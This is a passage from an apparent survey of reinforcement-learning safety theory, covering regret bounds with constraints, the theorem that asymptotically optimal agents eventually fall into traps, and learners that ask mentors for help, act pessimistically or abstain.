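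Yu and colleagues' algorithm adds a weighted safety score to the reward and plans optimistically for the sum. It divides T steps into blocks of T^(1/3) steps, so a million steps make 10,000 blocks of 100. After each block, it raises the weight if the score was below the threshold and lowers it if the score was above. They proved that both the regret and the total violation of the threshold grow no faster than about T^(2/3). The best earlier rate for problems of this kind was T^(3/4). For a million steps, the two rates give 10,000 and about 31,600, ignoring constants and logarithms.

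This is an improvement, but the violation is a running total in which safe steps cancel unsafe ones. If the threshold is 0.9, a step with a safety score of 0 adds 0.9 to the total and a step with a score of 1 subtracts 0.1, so nine perfectly safe steps cancel one completely unsafe step. That is reasonable for limiting a factory's average emissions, but not for preventing explosions. The learner is also optimistic about the safety score, because it plans using the most favourable plausible value of the combined objective.

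The proof assumes that the learner knows in advance by how much some policy can exceed the threshold, as well as the bias spans of an optimal policy for both the reward and the score. Yu and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm could reach a rate of √T. They also explain why their method may fail in "multichain" problems, where the world can split into several parts that the learner never leaves. These problems include worlds with an avoidable fatal state.

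### Resets and simulators

Restarting the agent is the surest way to make mistakes reversible. Fruit and colleagues point out that episodic problems, such as Atari games, satisfy their starting assumption because the agent restarts after each episode. If an episode lasts at most 200 steps, even an agent that dies returns to the start within 200 steps.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, proved a limit on regret for this setting that doesn't depend on the diameter or episode length. They assume that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, so a fatal step can lose at most 1. Over K episodes, the regret is at most about √(SAK) + S⁸A³, again leaving out constants and logarithms. For large K the first term dominates, and it matches the best possible rate. With 20 states and 4 actions, though, the second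 term is about 1.6 trillion, so the limit is informative only after more than that many episodes.

A learner that dies in 50 of its first 1,000 episodes loses at most 50 units of reward from those deaths. If each death destroys a helicopter, the regret doesn't include the price of 50 replacements unless the designer has included it in the reward. Without that price, a crash adds no more regret than a completed flight that earns no reward. The assumption that every mistake can be undone holds by construction, but only while the owner can afford replacements, and replacing a helicopter doesn't undo an injury to a bystander.

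A simulator avoids these problems. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a random outcome for any state and action the learner queries. The learner can query the lever, get the outcome "dead", and then query it again. In weakly communicating MDPs, the number of samples needed to find a policy within ε of the optimum grows with SA × span/ε². For our twenty states, with a span of 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 80,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

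Zurek and Chen also extend the analysis to general MDPs, including those with traps, where the number of samples depends on the span and an additional parameter, B. Traps therefore don't prevent learning if the learner can study them without entering them. But the simulator has to give the right probability of death for each action, which someone must already have found out. If the simulator treats a fatal lever as harmless, an agent that has learned from it will pull that lever in the real environment.

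## Proofs that thorough exploration ends in a trap

A learner with an accurate simulator can find out that an action is fatal without taking it. Otherwise, it has to decide whether to act before it knows, and a short calculation shows that no decision rule works well in every world.

### Two worlds that look alike

In the earlier example, a familiar action gave a reward of 0.5 per step, and an untried lever gave either 1 per step forever (the good world) or 0 (the bad world). The learner can't tell the two worlds apart until it pulls the lever, so it has to behave the same way in both until then.

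If the learner has T steps in total and pulls the lever after τ of them, it loses 0.5τ in the good world by waiting and 0.5(T − τ) in the bad world by pulling. These losses add up to 0.5T whatever τ is, so at least one of them is 0.25T or more. The same bound holds for the average losses of a learner that randomizes, because they also add up to 0.5T. Over 1,000 steps, a learner loses 500 in the bad world if it pulls at once, 500 in the good world if it never pulls, and an average of 250 in each if it tosses a coin at the start to choose between the two.

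*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) contains the same argument for a single choice, made by a learner that has only watched recordings of the familiar action. If it takes the untried action with probability p, its regret is (1 − p)/2 in the good world and p/2 in the bad one, and the larger is never below 1/4. In that setting, one experimental trial identifies the world, and the learner can then choose without regret. Pulling a fatal lever also identifies the world, but the learner cannot recover from it.

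The most cautious rule has the same worst case as the most optimistic one, so the difficulty is not peculiar to optimism. But this tie depends on the numbers. If the bad world gave a reward of −30 per step, the rule with the smallest worst-case loss would pull the lever with only 1.6% probability, and it would lose about 0.49 per step on average in either world. The cautious learner can also still use new information, such as a warning or reassurance at step 500.

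*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two possible worlds with no action that is safe in both. In the first, one action gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the learner keeps taking it, and the other leads to a trap where the reward is 0. The second world swaps the two actions. The learner has to take one of them on its first step, so every algorithm has regret that grows linearly in at least one of the worlds. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a similar pair, taken from a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter, in which one action leads to "heaven" (a reward of 1 forever) and the other to "hell" (0 forever).

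### A more forgiving goal

Because no learner can guarantee low regret in every world, theorists have looked for less demanding standards. One is asymptotic optimality, which requires only that an agent eventually do as well as is possible from wherever it then is. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak form. Both compare the value of the agent's policy with the best value available from its current situation, on a scale where 1 means the maximum reward forever. The strong form requires the gap between the two values to shrink to zero with probability 1, while the weak form requires this only of the gap's average over all steps so far.

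An agent that is asymptotically optimal in both worlds of the two-world problem must eventually pull the lever with probability 1. Otherwise, there is a chance that its gap in the good world stays at 0.5 forever. In the bad world, pulling the lever kills the agent. Its gap is then zero, because no policy can improve a dead agent's outcome.

Leike states the dilemma in a sentence suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." Leike's reason is that any trap could turn out to hide a large reward, so an agent that meets this standard can't leave one untested. In *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes software for simulating such agents, Aslanides likewise advises treating the criterion with some skepticism.

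### The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem about this dilemma for all environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, which is a very large class. These environments can have infinitely many states and rules that change over time, and the agent never restarts. In the strong version of the theorem, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every such environment and the true environment satisfies an assumption called No Heaven, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

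The proofs concern the agent's destruction, and Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave its definition open. Destruction could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. They also sketch a definition based on the reader's judgement, in which the agent counts as destroyed if, at some point, the reader would look at its history and say so with a probability above 90%.

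An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a particular course of action, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if destruction is no longer accessible to it in this sense. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, would have to lose much of its normal capacity before it could no longer get itself destroyed, and they point out that even a pen gives a person the means to do so.

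The word "incapacitated" makes the theorem sound somewhat grimmer than it is. Cohen and colleagues concede that it doesn't suit a chess program, which cannot destroy itself. The term would also apply to an agent that had made itself permanently safe without losing anything it needed. The theorem rules out an agent that survives forever while its destruction remains possible.

The No Heaven assumption is that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not nearly the maximum on nearly all of the steps that matter to it. The assumption is needed because an agent that gets almost 1 per step forever has nothing to gain by exploring. If its designers decided to give it such rewards permanently and it recognised this, it could stop exploring.

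### Why the agent has to try everything

The proof depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the "Try Everything" lemma. The lemma covers any situation that recurs infinitely often and that a program can recognise, any course of action that a program can compute, and any number of steps. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will follow that course of action for that many steps from that situation infinitely often.

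Suppose the agent regularly passes a lever that it has pulled 1,000 times without effect. A second world could behave exactly like the true one until the 1,001st pull and then give the maximum reward forever. This second world is consistent with everything the agent has seen. It is also computable if the true world is, because a program only has to simulate the true world and count the pulls.

If the agent never pulls the lever again, it can never tell the twin from the true world, so it behaves the same way in both. Say its policy is worth 0.5. In the twin, pulling the lever would be worth 1, so the agent falls short by 0.5 every time it declines to pull. That gap never shrinks, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal in the twin. But the theorem assumes it is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, so it has to pull the lever a 1,001st time. Another twin pays out on the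 1,002nd pull, so the agent has to make that pull too, and so on without end.

The No Heaven assumption ensures that the gap between the policy's value and 1 does not shrink to zero. A value of 0.99 would leave a gap of 0.01 at every pass, which is enough for the contradiction, but there would be no lasting gap if the value approached 1.

The proof extends to longer plans one step at a time. Suppose the agent carries out the first two steps of a three-step plan infinitely often but completes the plan only 1,000 times. In the twin where the 1,001st completion leads to heaven, the agent is then one step from heaven infinitely often, so by the argument about the lever it must take that step.

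The twins' heaven closely resembles R-MAX's fictitious state, which also gives the maximum reward forever. R-MAX stops assuming that an action leads to this state after trying the action a set number of times, but an agent that has to be optimal in every computable environment can never drop that assumption.

### From trying everything to dying

The theorem follows from the lemma. If destruction is accessible infinitely often, some situation keeps recurring in which a certain course of action would destroy the agent with probability at least ε > 0. By the lemma, the agent carries out that course of action infinitely often. The agent's chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows.

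*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows how this kind of risk builds up, using the example of a delivery robot. The robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, against 80 for the safe route. But a robot that always takes the direct route completes only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for a total of about 8,900 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total after 112 trips.

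Baumann and colleagues use the example to criticise averages over many imaginary robots as a measure of how one robot will fare. The lemma also implies that an asymptotically optimal robot that had learned to prefer the safe route would still have to go through the crowd from time to time, in case the next trip led to heaven. Exploring less often would only delay its destruction. Even if the robot went through the crowd only once in every hundred trips, its chance of surviving 100,000 trips would be about 0.004%.

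### The weak version

For some years it was unclear whether strongly asymptotically optimal agents could exist at all. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for all reasonable ways of discounting the future, none exists even for deterministic computable environments, but Leike stresses that their proof covers only agents that never randomize. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) then constructed Inq, an agent that randomizes and is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon is bounded. Its probability of exploring depends on how much it expects to learn and shrinks towards zero.

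The version of the theorem for weakly optimal agents replaces "infinitely often" with "regularly", which means on a positive share of all steps in the long run. Destruction then either happens or stops being regularly accessible. If a weakly optimal agent comes near a cliff only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, or 20 times in the first million steps, it can leave the cliff alone, because whatever it misses there has no effect on its long-run average. If it comes near the cliff on 1% of all steps, it has to keep testing the edge.

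The earlier work doesn't make it entirely clear whether posterior sampling falls under this version. Cohen and colleagues class it as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike proved a different property, that its expected gap shrinks to zero, and left the weak form open. The question matters less because Cohen and colleagues say that posterior sampling, Inq and a third agent, BayesExp, all obey the lemma, even in worlds where heaven is accessible.

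Cohen and colleagues note that optimism yields weak asymptotic optimality only in a restricted set of environments, and that upper confidence bounds have no obvious extension to worlds without a finite set of states. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to optimistic algorithms such as R-MAX and UCRL2. Their dangers follow from how they value untried actions.

### Why a weak demand makes a strong result

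Theorists already knew that agents designed for low regret fall into traps. According to Kosoy, algorithms with low regret in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they include a phase of random exploration. Asymptotic optimality is a less demanding goal because it ignores past losses, so a designer might have hoped that an agent could achieve it while remaining cautious.

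Cohen and colleagues describe asymptotic optimality as much weaker than low regret, and see their theorem as the more substantial result for that reason, but low regret doesn't imply the strong form of asymptotic optimality. In Leike's example, one slot machine pays 0 and another pays 1, and a gambler pulls the bad one only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After a million steps the gambler's regret is only 20, but the value gap is at least 1 − γ at each bad pull, so the policy is not strongly optimal. The example doesn't conflict with the weak form, which allows rare lapses.

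Asymptotic optimality ignores any finite number of steps, so an agent can be "arbitrarily lazy", as Leike puts it. It could take the familiar action for a billion steps before trying anything new and still meet the definition. The theorem therefore doesn't establish when the agent will be destroyed, and the agent could survive for longer than anyone would run it.

### Priors that nobody can learn

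The theorem is about agents that must succeed in every environment. A designer could instead settle for good performance on average, weighting each environment by its prior probability. A prior is learnable if some algorithm's average regret per step tends to zero as the agent becomes more patient, that is, as γ approaches 1.

A prior with traps generally fails this test. If the good and bad worlds with the lever are equally likely, every rule loses 0.25 per step on average. If the good world has a 90% probability, the best rule is to pull the lever at once, which still loses 0.05 per step on average because the learner dies in the bad world. Patience doesn't reduce either loss. Some loss always remains when two worlds with positive probability look the same to a learner that stays safe but require different irreversible choices.

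Kosoy concludes that a learner needs prior knowledge of its environment to overcome the problem. Kosoy doesn't consider this requirement excessive, because for any task that a person can do, someone already has the knowledge. The difficulty is transferring it to the algorithm, especially when it is partly intuitive.

Some priors with traps can be learned, however. Suppose the agent can see a gauge while it takes the familiar action. At each step, the gauge independently reads "danger" with probability 80% in the bad world and 20% in the good one. An agent that waits for 21 readings and follows the majority is wrong about one time in a thousand. By waiting, it loses 10.5 units of reward in the good world and nothing in the bad one. As the agent becomes more patient, it can take more readings, so its average loss per step tends to zero even though one of the worlds contains a fatal state.

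Without the gauge, the loss in the two-world argument can't be blamed on optimism, because every rule loses at least 0.25 per step on average in one of the worlds. Optimism is at fault when there is a gauge, because the agent could safely find out which world it is in but pulls the lever before reading it, since the good world is still possible. If the worlds are equally likely, the optimistic agent dies half the time, while an agent that waits for 21 readings dies about one time in 2,000.

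### Ways out of the theorem

No machine meets the theorem's conditions, because Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments cannot itself be computable. But computable agents can face the same trap. In the version with two worlds and a lever, a trivial program is asymptotically optimal, and it still dies in the bad world. Cohen, Catt and Hutter note that Inq, too, would be computable for many smaller classes of environments, such as finite ones.

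A more serious objection is that the class of all computable environments includes worlds whose laws change tomorrow. Someone who has pulled a lever 1,000 times doesn't normally wonder whether the next pull will open heaven. The lemma depends on the twins, so it doesn't apply to a learner that rules out such worlds from the start. That learner needs only enough trials to learn how each lever works, instead of infinitely many. But it still has to decide whether to pull levers it has never tried, and one of those could open heaven without any change in the laws of nature.

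Thorough exploration succeeds in some classes of environments. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) proves that, for any countable class of suitably stable environments, a single policy can approach the best long-run average reward in all of them. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* establishes a similar result for ergodic MDPs. Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent that has behaved as badly as possible can switch to the best policy and, in the limit, lose nothing by having started late. He proved that, in such an environment and with suitable discounting, an agent whose expected gap from optimal performance shrinks to zero also has low regret.

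Recoverability depends on how heavily the agent discounts future rewards as well as on its environment. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of an immediate one. A pit that takes 1,000 steps to leave is almost as bad as a fatal state, however long the agent lives. Leike points out that under this kind of discounting, even worlds without traps generally fail his recoverability condition.

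These results mostly assume forgiving worlds in place of dangerous ones. The real world may have a more useful structure, in which traps exist but have warning signs. The same physical laws hold everywhere and most small disturbances die out, so a person can learn about a cliff by dropping a stone off it instead of jumping. Someone who tries a new food is unsure how it will taste but fairly confident that it isn't poisonous. Such exploration is safe as long as that confidence is justified. It helps less with a new pathogen or an unfamiliar technology, where a small test may not reveal the danger and the choice is again between taking a risk and staying permanently ignorant.

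The remaining option is to give up asymptotic optimality. One co-author of the 2020 paper wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous forever. By the theorem's standard he was not asymptotically optimal, but that hardly seems a fault. A Bayes-optimal agent can likewise stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile, although whether it stops at the right point depends on its prior. Cohen and colleagues instead built an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor and eventually does at least as well as that mentor. They knew of no agent with a stronger guarantee for general computable environments, apart from those their theorem shows to be doomed.

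## Proofs about learners that ask for help or abstain

A learner facing the untried lever can avoid the two-world problem by asking someone who knows what the lever does. One question is enough, and asking is safe. But if nobody has ever pulled the lever, a careful mentor will leave it alone and the learner will copy him, missing the reward in the good world as the cautious rule did. Because this kind of help only passes on existing knowledge, theorists usually compare the learner with its mentor instead of with the best possible policy, and count the questions it needs to do about as well as the mentor.

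### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models the problem as a series of rounds. In each round the learner sees an input, such as a medical scan, and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates an action. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The learner tries to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

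Small risks compound when payoffs are multiplied across rounds instead of averaged. A learner that runs a 0.1% risk in each of a million rounds has an average payoff of 0.999, but its chance of surviving all the rounds is around 10⁻⁴³⁵. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret to tend to zero as the number of rounds T grows. They also want the number of questions to grow more slowly than T, so that the learner asks in a shrinking share of rounds.

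The learner never observes its payoffs, just as someone who survives a risky action doesn't find out how likely she was to survive. All its knowledge comes from the mentor's demonstrations, so it needs some way to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues make an assumption they call local generalization. If the learner sees input x and copies the action that the mentor chose for another input x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's at x by at most L times the distance between x and x′. With L = 1 and a distance of 0.01, the copied action adds at most one percentage point of risk.

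### Why a few questions aren't enough in general

Plaut and colleagues proved that even with this assumption, every learner that asks in a shrinking share of rounds has a worst-case regret that tends to 1. This means that in some worlds the mentor is perfectly safe but the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe.

In their construction, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, an interval divided into many equal sections. Each section has one right action and one wrong one, with no pattern across sections, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. The right action is always safe. The wrong action is safe at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is L divided by twice the number of sections.

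Suppose a learner faces a million rounds and 31,600 sections, L is 1, and it asks 1,000 questions. About 97% of the sections never get a question, so the learner has to guess there, and it guesses wrong about 484,000 times. Each wrong guess has an average chance of 1 in 126,000 of being fatal, and the learner's chance of surviving all of them is about 2%. With 100 million rounds, 10,000 questions and a million sections, its chance of survival is about four in a million.

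The construction needs more sections than the learner has questions, but fewer than there are rounds. If there were no more sections than questions, the learner could ask about most of them. With as many sections as rounds, the risks would be so small that a learner that was wrong every time would still have about a 78% chance of survival. In the dangerous worlds within this range, the learner fails even if it knows L and all the inputs in advance.

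### Mentors whose policy can be learned

A mentor's choices usually follow some pattern, and the positive result covers mentors whose policy belongs to a class that the learner knows and that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Surgeons who operate on every spot wider than some cutoff form a class with a VC dimension of 1, because none of them would operate on a 3 mm spot but leave a 4 mm one. In the construction above, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit.

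Plaut and colleagues assume either that the VC dimension is finite and the inputs don't cluster too tightly around a few points, or that the Littlestone dimension is finite. A finite Littlestone dimension is a stricter requirement than a finite VC dimension, and it limits how many mistakes an adversary can force by choosing the inputs. In both cases, their algorithm's total regret and rate of asking go to zero.

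The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. This limits the number of mistakes. The algorithm also asks before taking an action if it has no record of the mentor choosing that action for a nearby input, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

These conditions on the class are the same ones learners need when no mistake is catastrophic, so Plaut and colleagues conclude that any class that is learnable without catastrophic risk is also learnable with it, as long as the learner can ask for help. But the result depends heavily on local generalization. Without it, any departure from the mentor's action might be fatal, and they show that a learner can't reliably avoid catastrophe even if the class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are well spread.

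### A threshold for familiarity

In that model, avoiding catastrophe is the learner's only goal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to learners that also want reward, in MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. It defines regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's when both start from the same state. The reward lost by entering a trap therefore counts as regret even if the learner then acts as well as it can. If the mentor goes to heaven on the first step and the learner goes to hell, the regret is T − 1.

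At each step, a default algorithm that would do well if no mistake were fatal proposes an action. The learner then checks its record of unfamiliar states where it asked for help. If the mentor chose the proposed action in a state within a distance ε of the current one, the learner takes it. Otherwise it asks. The threshold is

ε = T^(−1/(n+1)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. For a million steps in two dimensions, this is 1,000,000^(−1/3), or 0.01.

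Suppose the state is a robot's position on a floor one metre square, so the threshold is one centimetre. The default algorithm proposes going forward. If the mentor has gone forward from a recorded point 8 mm away, the robot goes forward. If the nearest such point is 3 cm away, the robot asks for help, even if it has seen the mentor turn left from a point 2 mm away.

A smaller threshold makes mistakes less dangerous but requires more questions. Covering the floor at one-centimetre intervals takes roughly 10,000 questions for each action. The learner also asks about 100,000 questions at random to correct the default algorithm. At ten seconds per answer, these would take a mentor about 278 hours. In the simplest case, with a Littlestone dimension of 1 and L = 1, the default algorithm then makes at most ten mistakes on average. Each adds at most 0.01 to the risk of going astray, so the total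 risk is at most 0.1. Going astray can lose the learner up to a million units of reward, so the learner's expected regret is at most about 100,000, or 0.1 per step.

This guarantee improves so slowly that reducing the added risk from 0.1 to 0.01 takes a run a million times longer. It is also weaker in higher dimensions. With ten dimensions and a million steps, the threshold is about 0.28 and the learner asks about 534,000 questions at random. With a hundred dimensions, it asks about 934,000, so it is hardly self-sufficient. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when there are many dimensions and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the learner recorded demonstrations at the start so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

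The assumption that similar states call for similar actions is also least reliable near danger, where it matters most. A hiker with a one-metre stride can safely step forward when she is 1.001 m from a cliff edge, but not when she is 0.999 m from it. These positions are 2 mm apart, so L must be at least 500 per metre. If the default algorithm wrongly proposes a step forward at 0.999 m, a one-centimetre threshold won't stop it, because the mentor has stepped forward from a point well under a centimetre away. The algorithm doesn't use L, so it can't detect the problem.

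Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, a spot on an X-ray that abruptly becomes more dangerous above 3 mm. They answer that a good encoding would treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as dissimilar. That is true, but such an encoding already reflects where the danger begins, which is much of what the learner was supposed to find out. The learner doesn't have to construct the encoding, but it does need exact distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and note that building one remains a major open problem.

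### What the mentor has to be good at

If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, he has only a 37% chance of getting through a million steps without one, and so does a learner with zero regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell accept this limit and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe.

A safe mentor doesn't always have to be skilled. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can approach optimal reward as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. But Kosoy assumes finitely many states and hypotheses, so the agent can eventually ask about every state. The learner in the 2025 paper can handle infinitely many states, but it learns only from demonstrations and never from rewards, so it can't discover that a clumsy mentor's policy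 could be improved.

The mentor also does not have to recognise every danger, if he chooses the actions himself. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with schemes in which a supervisor watches the agent and blocks risky moves. For example, a pilot might never make a complicated sequence of control inputs, simply because it is unfamiliar, but fail to see the danger when an autopilot begins it.

### Mentee

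Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues built, needs no measure of distance between states. It starts with prior beliefs about the environment, which can be any computable one, and about the mentor's policy. At each step it either takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under its beliefs or lets the mentor choose. It defers to the mentor with probability

p = Σₘ Σₖ [1/(m²(m + 1))] · min{1, (η/m) Vₘ,ₖ},

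where m runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on, and k runs from 0 to m − 1. Vₘ,ₖ is the information gain that Mentee expected, k steps ago, from letting the mentor act for m steps. The constant η sets how readily it defers.

For m = 1, the weight in front of the minimum is 1/2. If η is 0.1 and Mentee expects to gain 2 bits from one step of mentoring, this term adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the probability of deferring. The term grows in proportion to the expected gain until it levels off at 0.5, when the gain reaches 10 bits. Longer stretches of mentoring get smaller weights, and all the weights add up to 1.

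The probability of deferring tends to zero because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If it starts with 50 bits, it can't expect to gain 0.1 bits on more than 500 occasions. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would earn. It also learns to predict the results of its own policy, and it chooses whichever policy it expects to earn more. If Mentee's horizon stays bounded, its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's in the limit.

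However, only Mentee's exploration is safe. Cohen and colleagues concede that it may destroy itself when it exploits its beliefs. For example, suppose Mentee thinks the lever has a 60% chance of giving the maximum reward forever and a 40% chance of being fatal. On a scale where the maximum reward forever is worth 1, the lever is worth 0.6 and the familiar action 0.5, so Mentee pulls the lever as soon as it acts for itself, even if it has watched the mentor walk past the lever a thousand times. Mentee treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent, so it takes the mentor's reluctance as evidence about the mentor but not about the lever.

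Mentee satisfies the theorem even if the lever kills it, because the comparison with the mentor, like asymptotic optimality, starts from the agent's current situation. Plaut and colleagues point out this weakness, describing earlier reward guarantees for agents with mentors as relative to the errors an agent has already made.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, addressed the danger that remains when an agent acts on its own beliefs. They modified Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, which planned for the best of a finite set of possible worlds, so that it planned for the worst. Their agent ranks its models of the world by how strongly it believes them and selects from the top until the selected models' combined share of its belief exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case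 value across those models.

With β = 0.95, an agent that gives the lever a 40% chance of being fatal has to consider both possibilities. In the worse one the lever is worth 0, so the agent sticks with the familiar action. If the chance of death is only 4%, the model in which the lever is safe holds 96% of the agent's belief, which is more than β, so the agent ignores the fatal model and pulls the lever. Raising β to 0.97 makes the agent consider the fatal model again, and it refuses a gamble with an expected value of 0.96.

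This agent defers to its mentor when it suspects that the mentor could do much better. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates the value of the modeled mentor's policy in that world. It asks for help if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the mentor's value is 0.9 and the agent's is 0.5, it asks with 20% probability. It also asks whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Like Mentee, it eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's performance from its current situation, and the probability of asking goes to zero.

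Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem goes further than anything they could have proved for Mentee's choices. Take any event that has never happened and that the agent's models are rich enough to detect. The probability that the agent never causes it for the first time, except through an action the mentor chose, is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the agent's prior belief in the true world. The constant c compares that belief with its prior belief in a twin world, which is identical until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards.

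The "Try Everything" lemma also used twins, but here the untried action leads to hell instead of heaven. Until the event happens, no observation can distinguish the twin from the true world, so the agent's belief in the twin stays a fixed fraction of its belief in the true world. If β is close enough to 1, the twin is always among the models the agent considers. Any action that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks for help. This holds even if the designers don't know which event to worry about.

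In practice β may have to be extremely close to 1. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, 1 − β has to be below one in ten million to keep the probability of failure below 1%. Cohen and Hutter propose letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent becomes more confident of the true world before it takes over. If this raises w to 0.5, 1 − β only has to be below one in 20,000. With a prior that favours simple worlds, c is smaller for events that are complicated to describe, so a given β protects less against complicated disasters than against simple ones.

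The agent can't tell good unprecedented events from bad ones, so it avoids both. It can still do better than its mentor, because it can safely prefer a more rewarding action that has a precedent. If the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Computation is a larger obstacle, and Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as tractable only for very simple classes of models.

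### Abstaining when nobody can help

Mentors are expensive, and a learner may face a dangerous choice before help arrives. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026), the learner can instead abstain in any round, which always gives a reward of 0, or commit, which means following a policy it already has. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the loss can be arbitrarily large. The policy works well on one fully familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input.

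The first negative result concerns a learner that always commits in the first round, as standard algorithms do when they begin by trying every action. Suppose L is 1 and the first input is at distance 2 with probability 1/2, distance 4 with probability 1/4, distance 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. If the reward is 1 minus the distance, the possible losses grow as fast as their probabilities shrink, so the learner's expected regret is infinite. The expected loss would be finite if extreme inputs were rare enough for the average distance to be finite.

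The second result shows that caution can fail too. If every input is at distance T, committing might always give a reward of 1 or always give 1 − LT, and the learner can find out which only by committing. With T = 1,000 rounds and L = 1, committing once loses 999 in the bad case, and never committing loses 1,000 in the good case. As with the lever, no rule keeps the regret low in both cases.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region with a radius of ln T around the familiar input and abstains everywhere outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and commits in each cube until the upper bound on the reward there falls below zero. The learner is therefore optimistic inside the region, and the boundary limits its losses. Over a million rounds with L = 1, the radius is about 13.8, so one bad decision loses at most about 14 units.

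For any fixed distribution of inputs, the algorithm's average regret tends to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. In two dimensions, however, the main term of the regret bound grows as T^(3/4) × (ln T)³, which, ignoring constants, drops below T only after about 10²⁰ rounds. The learner also loses up to 1 unit each time it abstains outside the region when committing would have been fine.

The model is easier than a world with traps in two ways. First, Liaw and Plaut point out that no loss in it is irreparable in absolute terms, because a long enough run can make up for any finite loss, whereas a fatal state does more harm the longer the run would have been. Second, the learner can always abstain safely. This suits a program that reads scans and can leave the difficult ones unread, but doing nothing may cause harm when a car is in fast traffic or a surgeon is halfway through an operation.

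## Optimism about reward combined with pessimism about safety

Liaw and Plaut's learner fixes the size of its trusted region before the first round and can't expand it, whatever it observes there. If danger increases gradually and a learner can measure how close it is, the learner can instead start in a small known-safe set and enlarge that set as measurements come in. Several algorithms do this by assuming the best about reward and the worst about safety when uncertain.

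In a combined score like that of Yu and colleagues, a high reward can make up for a risk. The methods below prevent this by using a pessimistic estimate of safety to determine where the learner may go, and an optimistic estimate of reward only to rank the places that remain.

### Growing a safe region

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) considers a rover that collects rock samples on Mars. The ground is a grid of cells, and the rover knows which cell each move leads to, but not how valuable or safe a cell is. Each cell has a safety value g, such as minus the steepness of its slope, and the rover must never enter a cell where g is below a threshold h. The rover gets noisy readings of the reward and of g at each cell it visits.

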